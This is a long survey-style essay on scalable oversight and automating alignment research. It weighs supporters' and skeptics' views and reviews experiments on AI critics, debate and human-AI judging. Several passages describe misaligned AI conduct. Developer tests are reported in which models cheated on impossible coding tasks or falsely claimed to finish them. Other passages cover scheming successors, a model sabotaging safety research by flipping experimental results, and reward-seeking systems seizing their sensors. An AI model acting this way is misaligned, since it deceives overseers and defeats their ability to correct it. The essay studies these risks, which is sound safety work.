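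Leike replied that a strong version of the supporters' claim, that people working alone would never accept a bad alignment proposal, is probably false. He agreed that telling good proposals from merely good-looking ones will eventually be very difficult. He relies on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than equally assisted people are at writing them. He was also less hopeful about philosophy than about technical work. In *All of janleike's Comments + Replies* he describes a charismatic AI-written manifesto that is very persuasive and very hard to refute.

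Leike had warned that if proposals were no easier to evaluate than to write, nobody could convince others to adopt a good one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, expected the opposite problem, that people would adopt bad proposals too readily. He cited the history of philosophy and cryptography, where informal arguments have often hidden serious flaws. He added that even people who learned to distrust convincing arguments would have to decide at some point that they had looked for flaws long enough. Dai also asked Leike how likely it was that his plan would seem to work well without actually working.

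This group worries most about that possibility, because people usually improve a method by seeing it fail and then fixing it. Wentworth argues that a client who doesn't understand the work won't notice when something goes wrong, and so won't fix it. He recommends that the client become an expert, though even partial knowledge helps. He is closer to Leike here than he may appear, since Leike wants to delegate research in his own field. Wentworth would reply that nobody is yet an expert on aligning systems much smarter than people.

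Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people have to succeed on their first attempt with a system capable of killing everyone, and that they could not check an AI's plan for removing the danger if the plan was powerful enough to work. He does not ask for provable alignment or an exact match with human values. In a later discussion, he imagined the funder Open Philanthropy holding an essay contest about its own mistakes, in which the judges keep awarding the prize to essays that say AI is even less risky than the funder thinks. He asked how anyone could use such verdicts to train an AI whose views on alignment were better than the judges'.

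Joshua Clymer, who had proposed a way to hand safety work over to AI, answered that trainers don't need to reward the right conclusions. They can check whether a model changes its mind in response to evidence as a reasonable person would, and then let it reason for much longer than people could. His answer is good if people can recognize good reasoning even when they can't recognize good conclusions. But Yudkowsky's judges might well favor reasoning that reached the conclusions they wanted.

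This position leads to two predictions, one that is expensive to test and one that no safe experiment can test directly:

3. Long expert audits find serious flaws in much of the AI-written alignment research that has already passed review with AI critics. The measure is the share of accepted projects that the audit overturns. Wentworth says his view is testable but expensive to test, because it makes weak claims about many things and each needs a deep investigation. His view implies that such audits would already find flaws wherever people delegate work they don't understand.

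4. Oversight appears to work in every test that is safe to run, then fails with the first system able to do irreversible harm. No result below that level can confirm or refute this directly, though repeated success in predicting how the next, stronger model will behave should make it less plausible. The prediction has no date beyond the arrival of such a system.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer that uses its current AI agents, together with human researchers, to produce an overall safety assessment of the next generation, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that even if the current agents aren't scheming or sabotaging the research, the developer could still deploy a dangerously misaligned successor while confident that it was safe.

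Skeptics start with the difficulty of measurement. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they study proxies such as honesty tests, signals inside the network and smaller models deliberately made misaligned. They then have to judge what the results imply about the real system, and that judgment is fuzzy and hard to supervise. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* expected that some of the empirical research it proposes to automate doesn't measure what researchers think it does, but couldn't say which. Researchers and their reviewers may both overlook an unstated assumption of this kind.

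If people's judgments on such tasks are systematically wrong, agents trained on those judgments learn the same mistakes, and human review is unlikely to catch them. Training also changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 subtler ones that they catch 20% of the time. Review leaves 10 of the easy errors and 80 of the subtle ones, so subtle errors go from half of all errors to 89% of those that remain. An agent trained on these verdicts will make fewer of the easy errors, but it gets much less training signal to avoid the subtle ones.

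Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find agents' errors harder to spot than human researchers' errors. Agents face more pressure to win approval, and they make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more work than reviewers have time to read, and later agents may rely on concepts that people can't follow. When agents invent the metrics that other agents optimize, a flaw in one metric spreads to everything built on it.

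Current models provide some evidence for the skeptics' starting point, but not yet for the rest of their argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists dropped the aether, for example, after experiments and a better theory. This kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment it may come too late, because an overconfident assessment can lead developers to deploy a model before anyone finds the mistake.

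### How ten sound studies can mislead

An assessment can also go wrong even if no individual study goes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rest on the same unrecognized assumption about how AI agents work. They give no figures, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

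Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer before anyone studies it. An honest agent always passes a study. A schemer passes half the time if the shared assumption is right, and always if it is wrong, because the studies are then looking in the wrong place. The assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. A single study therefore has a

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

chance of passing a schemer, and suppose each paper reports that figure correctly. The agent passes all ten studies. Someone who treats the studies as independent puts a schemer's chance of doing this at

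0.55¹⁰ = 0.0025

which leaves about a 0.25% probability that the agent is a schemer. But the assumption is either right for all ten studies or wrong for all ten, so the actual chance is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101

and the probability that the agent is a schemer is 0.101 / 1.101, or 9.2%. The independent calculation makes the risk look about 36 times smaller than it is. Running a hundred such studies instead of ten would barely help, because the figure can't fall below 9.1% while the doubt about the assumption remains.

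A critic that reviewed the ten papers one at a time would find nothing to object to. To find the problem, it would have to notice that the papers share an assumption and estimate how likely that assumption is to be wrong. Some dependencies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique. Others are harder to see because they come from the agents' common training or from biases that all the reviewers share. A group of papers can also be dependent even when no two of them are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from engineers who write safety cases, who already draw networks of dependent evidence. They also consider having an agent choose a few key papers, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

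This is a problem for debate and recursive reward modeling because both rely on splitting a hard question into easier ones. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. A safety assessment combines probabilities that affect one another, and Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine them. Some of the smaller questions also still require judgment, such as how much researchers can infer about the next agent from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model. Splitting still helps if people judge each part better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

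These authors do not oppose debate. Irving helped invent it, and he worked with Buhl and Pfau on the safety case sketch that supporters cite. The authors treat combining correlated evidence as a research problem and propose experiments on it. In their paper, they thank Leike for review and discussion.

### The exchange between Pfau and Leike

Earlier in 2026, Pfau made a version of this argument to Leike in the comments on Leike's essay about automated alignment research. Pfau argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, while a field run by one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose that protection. Leike agreed this was worth worrying about. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice correlated errors and change the models' instructions to avoid them.

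Pfau next argued that people can't set the fuzzy judgments aside and check them separately. An agent writing ordinary code decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns to report, and nobody can double-check every such choice. Leike answered that most of these choices don't matter much, but conceded that getting better performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points.

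Pfau and Leike also disagreed about what happens as models pass human ability. Pfau thought the models' judgment would drift once there was less human work to anchor it. Leike thought models could automate research at a human level without generalizing far beyond people, since developers can collect data from alignment researchers directly. Going much further, in his view, would be a problem for the automated researcher to solve. Pfau replied that the greater danger was models becoming too good in ways nobody could follow. An agent that reads and writes years' worth of research in a week may develop a sense of what is promising that it can't explain. People would then have to let that sense guide the research or give up much of the speed.

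Leike's first answer is the least convincing of these because it depends on people noticing the errors that Pfau expects them to miss. His second is probably right about most choices, but in the calculation above one shared assumption was enough. His answer about human-level research is stronger because it limits how far models have to depart from work that people understand, provided that developers stop there and check.

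Two predictions follow from this argument:

5. Reviewers with AI critics catch a smaller share of the errors in AI-written research than in human research of similar difficulty, and that share falls as agents train against the reviewers' verdicts. The comparison has to use projects with known errors. The effect could appear with current agents, and should grow as agents take over more of the fuzzy work.

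6. Safety assessments built from many AI-written studies are overconfident, even when the studies are individually sound. Researchers could have people and agents forecast groups of related events, then check whether those that they called 99% certain happened 99% of the time. This becomes most dangerous late in automation, when agents assemble the assessments themselves.

### How far the recursion goes

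Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, is skeptical that debate and similar methods will scale to arbitrarily powerful models. He still calls scalable oversight a good research direction and is reasonably optimistic that it can help people oversee AI systems somewhat smarter than themselves. He thinks researchers should focus on systems with roughly human or somewhat superhuman general ability, though these might be far better than people at particular tasks. He would also like researchers to assume that the AI may be trying to subvert the oversight, and to test whether it could.

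Skeptics disagree with Leike less than their label suggests, since Leike doesn't expect these methods to scale indefinitely either. The unresolved question is whether the methods work across a wide enough range of model capability for a human-level automated researcher to find better ones before oversight fails. If its discoveries come too slowly, or people can't tell which are correct, oversight will fail before a replacement is ready.

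In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, debated a more optimistic researcher who compared aligning successive generations of models to mathematical induction. That researcher argued that current models are well aligned and each generation is only slightly smarter than the one before, so each can help align the next. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working, but he expected the jumps between generations to get bigger because AI capabilities grow exponentially. He also said from experience that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems directly.

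Whether the steps are growing depends on the unit. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles with each generation, from one hour to two to four, the difference in hours grows while the ratio stays the same. Another participant in the discussion argued that the ratio matters more. Suppose people can split a two-hour task into two one-hour tasks. The older model then completes both with probability

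0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

compared with 0.5 for the newer model, and the comparison comes out the same at every doubling. The same participant had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and said that this measure had risen roughly in a straight line.

Hubinger replied that people may not be able to split up the task of overseeing a smarter system in this way. That objection seems right. Neither the length of tasks a model can do nor its benchmark score measures how well it can judge its successor's work. The relevant figure would be the share of a new model's flaws that its predecessor finds, tracked over several generations.

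Hubinger most fears that a misaligned model will sabotage safety research. A model that can't take over the world can still align its successor with its own goals if people use it to design that successor. It might do this with very small changes, such as flipping the sign of an experimental result. Bowkis and colleagues, by contrast, assume that nobody intends the errors. Hubinger gave each of the scenarios he worried about less than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

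Christiano's position lies between the camps. He has defended the claim that checking work is easier than producing it, but in a 2023 comment he wrote that debate and a related method, iterated amplification, were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He considered obfuscated arguments a large part of the obstacle. Wei Dai's later question to Leike, quoted in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, confirms that Christiano wrote the comment.

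Christiano broadly agreed with Leike's case for optimism, but he was more worried about letting AI systems act and then judging the results. A system rewarded for good-looking results may eventually find that the surest way to get the reward is to seize control of the sensors or computers that determine it. Judging proposed actions before they are carried out avoids this, but reduces performance when the model knows things about the consequences that its overseers don't. Christiano thought neither problem was serious yet, and that people might get huge amounts of research out of AI before the risk of a takeover became significant. He described Leike as more hopeful than he was about having agents report every problem they know of in another agent's work.

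In a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described how a critic might keep up. The planning and supervising models would share most of one network and learn from the same data, so whatever made one more capable should help the other. His own research was on the case where this fails because the planner uses something it has learned that the supervisor doesn't draw on when answering questions.

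Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano expected to see trouble in advance. He thought researchers could almost certainly reproduce reward hacking in safe experiments and measure whether their remedies worked. He also said these experiments could mislead them, because training against human evaluators might remove failures that people can recognize and leave those that appear only above human level.

The skeptics in this group predict the following:

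7. AI critics keep improving people's judgments up to roughly human-level or somewhat superhuman systems, then stop being reliable. Success within that range supports the view as much as it supports Leike's. The test is how judges' accuracy changes as the policy becomes much more able than they are, and Greenblatt gives no date for reaching that range.

8. If capability gaps widen as Hubinger expects, each new model becomes harder for its predecessor to oversee. The measure is the share of deliberately planted sabotage that one generation catches in work by the next, with the same amount of human help each time. A share that held steady over several generations would count against him, while a steady fall would count against the comparison with induction. Researchers could start measuring this with existing models.

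## Do AI critiques make human evaluators more accurate?

AI critiques help people find more flaws, at least in summaries and code. It is less clear that they help people reach more correct verdicts, and people working with an AI often judge less accurately than the AI alone. The clearest exception is a 2025 fact-checking experiment in which people judged only the cases where the AI was unsure.

### More flaws found in summaries

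In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of longer texts. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, including a set in which they deliberately put a hard-to-detect flaw. Six labelers worked on each question, three without help and three with up to eight critiques from a model. The labelers had no time limit and came from the same pool that had supplied the model's training data.

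The labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They reported a flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. They might have noticed more real problems, or the critiques might have persuaded them to report flaws that weren't real. To find out, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries record the flaws they had planted. Labelers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without.

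Of the other complaints, 71% were judged valid when the labelers had the model's help and 73% when they did not. But the labelers made more complaints overall with help. Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure verdicts directly, by asking labelers which of two summaries was better and comparing their choices with those of five people working without help. Critiques written by people made the labelers more accurate, while those written by the model produced a small improvement that could have been chance. The researchers gave up on the experiment because it needed so much labeling. The test was also hard for critiques to pass, because a labeler who acted on a flaw that all five unaided people had missed would be marked wrong.

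In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the 50% figure "a surprisingly strong result", because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He added that the labelers may not have been very careful. If so, critiques would help careful reviewers less.

The same researchers also found a positive discriminator-critique gap on logic puzzles and a negative one on multiple-choice reading questions. Their method slightly favors critiques, because a person discards the invalid ones, while nobody corrects the model's own estimate of whether an answer is flawed. A gap of zero therefore wouldn't prove that a model's critiques include every flaw it can detect.

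### How more flaws can mean worse verdicts

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject 100 programs, 20 of which have a serious bug. A critic points out bugs the reviewer would have missed, but it also raises convincing objections to programs that work. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
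| Working programs rejected (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 86 | 80 |

With the critic, the reviewer catches 60% more of the buggy programs but makes more mistakes overall, missing six fewer bugs and rejecting twelve more working programs. The critic might still be worth using if a missed bug does more than twice as much harm as a wrongly rejected program.

The result also depends on how many programs are buggy. With the critic, the reviewer catches 80% of buggy programs instead of 50% and rejects 20% of working ones instead of 5%. If p is the share of programs with bugs, the critic breaks even when

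(0.80 − 0.50) × p = (0.20 − 0.05) × (1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3. Above that, the critic makes the reviewer more accurate, and below it, less. Better models write fewer buggy programs, so a critic that raises accuracy today could lower it later even if it gets no worse at its job.

Something like this may have happened in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), where five employees of a company that reviews AI-generated video ads looked for scenes that showed the product incorrectly. By majority vote, they marked 58% of scenes as wrong when they could see an AI's findings. When the findings were hidden, each reviewer marked 26% on average. A majority vote and an average aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. We can't tell from these figures which is closer to the truth. The reviewers may have missed real defects without the AI, since one reviewer's attention faded.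 But a single click turned an AI finding into a reviewer's mark, which made it easy to approve a false one.

Critiques can also make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, this could easily be chance. But if a shared critique does pull its readers toward the same rating, their agreement is weaker evidence that the rating is right than agreement among people who judged the paper separately.

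### Critics for code

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors could run the code and spent about fifty minutes on a typical review, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

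With CriticGPT's help, the contractors wrote much more thorough reviews than they did alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. These reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than reviews by people alone. The contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and often deleted comments, but less often added any. Working this way protects somewhat against a critic's false alarms, but very little against the bugs it misses.

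The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed. When it listed more, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. All the programs in the two main tests had known bugs, so the experiment can't show how often a reviewer using CriticGPT would reject a working program.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another contractor, who found in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Some of that difference comes from selection, because the first group contained only answers CriticGPT had flagged. There was also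 no answer key, so the 24% would include any cases in which a contractor believed a mistaken critique.

False alarms remain a problem for AI reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models that judged on their own whether code met its requirements, and found that they often rejected correct code. More elaborate instructions could make this worse. People might have dismissed many of the mistaken objections, but the models' explanations could be persuasive even when the verdict was wrong.

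People can also help a model repair code. In *ELABORATION* (2025), a benchmark of people and models working together on competitive programming, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 75% of bugs when an automatic tool had identified them correctly and 87% when it had accurate human feedback. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and fixing a known bug is a different task from deciding whether a program has bugs.

### Human judges of debates

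Michael and colleagues gave judges questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read, so a judge without help could only guess between two answers. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people, but only 74% of the time in consultancy, where nobody argued the other side. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, and the difference was not significant.

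Judges were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4. Supporters can cite this pattern because they expect the same shift as AI debaters improve, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers collected data for the four conditions at partly different times.

Judges got about 24 of the 154 human debates wrong. In 46% of those, the honest debater failed to use important evidence that a better debater might have used. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. This is Wentworth's worry about juries, but it happened in only about nine debates. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident in a debate's outcome, they were right 88% of the time.

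In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that Akbir Khan and colleagues got AI models to debate well in 2024, and that human judges then did better with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4's earlier failure may therefore have been due more to its debating poorly than to a flaw in debate as a method. Michael acknowledged that his own positive result came from a single kind of task, and results with AI judges on other tasks have been less encouraging. Neither comparison tested whether the judges were more accurate than an AI that read the story and answered by itself.

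### Does a person with an AI beat the AI alone?

If an AI gives more accurate verdicts alone than a person does with its help, the person is introducing more mistakes than they correct. People might still want to be involved for reasons other than accuracy.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with an unreliable AI model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the model alone or people without it. One test covered factual knowledge and the other covered reading comprehension. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts helped.

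Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found a less impressive explanation for the result on factual questions. In both the original experiment and a replication, people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would be more accurate than the person or the model alone, but only while people know things the model doesn't. The evidence is indirect, since people probably also had longer conversations about harder questions. On the reading questions, conversation length made no difference to accuracy, so the explanation may not apply there.

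Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people had little knowledge of their own to add. They gave each of 192 online participants four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the AI, an early version of GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterward, which was significantly below the AI's 75%.

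They did catch some of its mistakes. The AI had been wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. But for their overall accuracy to come out at 71%, they must also have been wrong in about 103 of the 576 cases where the AI had been right:

(576 − 103 + 72) / 768 = 0.71

Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people checked the AI. In 20 of them, the AI switched to arguing for the correct answer during the chat. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from what the AI told them, or both.

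Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reading both sides seems to have made people less likely to defer to the AI, but it didn't make them more accurate than the AI.

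More time and better pay didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of AI-written questions to research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would be useful, so this was a weak form of help. More worryingly, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study. GPT-4's answer doesn't seem to have helped the main group much, though ten people is too few for a reliable comparison.

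These results fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Recchia and colleagues note that the two together usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, and beat both when the people were better. For the studies from 2022 and 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear average effect.

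### Giving people only the uncertain cases

That pattern suggests giving people only the cases where they are still better than the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 online workers, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

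The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of identical verdicts as a measure of its confidence. For 280 sentences this was 62% or less. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to

87.7 + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 89.3%

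So people added accuracy on only about one sentence in seven. Jain and colleagues then tested several ways for the AI to help the workers with the uncertain sentences. Showing them search results and quotations that the AI had selected raised individual workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. When the workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, a very short debate, didn't help either.

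When workers saw the selected evidence, their majority votes on the uncertain sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But these workers had more practice than those who produced the 89.3% result, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, practiced workers without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and workers who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those without help. Dividing the work between the AI and the workers therefore improved on the AI alone even without assistance, while the benefit of assistance depended on who received it.

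This method can't catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The fact-checker's accuracy implies about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125, more than half, never reached a person. The labels treated as correct also came from careful human raters, so the experiment would count an AI's correct answer as an error wherever those raters were wrong.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well their confidence predicts their errors. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that audit patient records and pass some cases to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy with human review, GPT-5.4 had to send the clinician 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. The comparison is about how well the agents choose cases for review, and a real clinician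 would also make mistakes in reviewing them.

### What the two sides can claim

Supporters predicted that people with a critic would judge more accurately than the same people without one. Experiments on summaries support this prediction when accuracy is measured by the number of planted flaws people catch, and experiments on code point the same way. The evidence that critics help people reach correct verdicts is much weaker. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposed a test that could measure both. Researchers would deliberately make some answers better and others worse, then see how accurately people judged them with different kinds of help. A critic that made people suspicious of everything would do badly on this test, although it could do well on one where researchers only planted flaws.

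Most skeptics never doubted that critics could find flaws, so the flaw counts shouldn't change their minds. Skeptics who expect oversight to fail unnoticed have better evidence in the finding that freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Supporters can fairly reply that GPT-4 hadn't been trained as a critic. They can also point out that the freelancers were mostly working outside their own fields, whereas Leike wants alignment researchers to judge alignment research. But the contractors who tested CriticGPT were experienced programmers, and in 2024 they were already worse than the critic at finding planted bugs.

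Jain and colleagues argue that people shouldn't rely on AI raters alone, even if those raters are usually more accurate, because future models might deliberately sabotage the rating process. None of these experiments tested people against an AI pursuing a hidden goal. The participants who did best against GPT-3.5 often caught it contradicting itself, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this would probably not work against a model good at deception.

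## Do critiques still help when the judge is much weaker than the model?

Supporters expect critiques to help as much or more as the gap in ability between models and their judges widens, and skeptics expect them to help less or become harmful. Researchers have tested this by pairing strong models with weaker judges, mostly without training any of the models on the judges' verdicts. Critics helped most when the judge was worse than the critic at spotting errors but could still check the critic's claims. The weakest judges usually gained nothing. But most of these judges were small AI models standing in for people, and people don't always respond to arguments the way small models do.

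### Judging without a critic

A judge working alone misses more errors as the gap between it and the model widens. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged samples of one another's answers. As the answering model got stronger, judges caught a much smaller share of its wrong answers and recognized only slightly more of its right ones. More capable judges generally did better, but when the answering model was strong, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful for filtering out wrong answers than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

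This gives a critic more to contribute as models improve. But the critic has to find subtler mistakes, and the judge has to recognize them once the critic points them out.

### Early experiments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) put the judge at a disadvantage to the debaters by withholding information. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but a tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time.

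The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. Supporters predict this pattern. But these judges were able to follow the arguments, and their only disadvantage was that they didn't have the story.

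In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability rather than information. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets, including mathematics, science and logic, before four judges. On the text questions with no hidden article, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, both did worse after a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Only one of the four judges clearly gained, which is weak evidence for debate, though the results fit the idea that the gap in ability between judge and debaters can be too narrow or too wide. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but this effect was much smaller than the one Khan and colleagues had found.

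Debate did better at a task that more closely resembles training, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. When the model chose wrongly, judges who heard only from it usually accepted its answer. Judges caught the mistake much more often when an opponent argued against the answer, but they also rejected more of the correct answers.

### Which weak judges benefit from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. In their version of debate, one copy of the stronger model solves a problem, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After further speeches from both, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic is free to agree, it can also defend a correct solution when the judge doubts it. In the consultancy comparison, the first copy defends its solution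 and there is no critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The judge always saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The gap was widest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve 12.5%. The authors later added three sets of mathematics problems in a post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which gives these scores:

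| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
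| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The scores are macro-F1, which the authors preferred to accuracy because judges in consultancy tend to approve too much. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100. The judge is 60% accurate without having distinguished anything. F1 combines precision (how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve that verdict receive it). For the verdict "correct", this judge has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so

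F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75

For the verdict "incorrect", which it never gives, F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.375.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favor debate just because judges split their verdicts more evenly between approval and rejection after one. A coin flip would score about 0.49 on the same 100 solutions, although it is less accurate than approving everything. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen models on code. If the judges had approved solutions at random, as often as they actually did, debate would have led consultancy by about 0.01, compared with the actual lead of 0.14. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for those models on code, and by about 11 on the puzzles with both pairs of models. So the improvement is real, though for code it looks only about half as large in plain accuracy as in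 macro-F1.

Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, but it clearly beat showing the judge only the solution in just four. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy's one-sided defense had misled the judge. On code, a prompt with simpler instructions raised the larger Qwen judge's score with the solution alone from 0.661 to 0.746 and halved debate's lead over consultancy.

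In the original experiments on code and puzzles, successful critics helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate cut the rate of wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of wrongful rejections about the same. Opus 4.5 was unusual because it had been too harsh on puzzle solutions when it judged them alone. The critic's opening raised its approval rate by 33 percentage points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws in correct ones.

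### A better critic and a judge that checks

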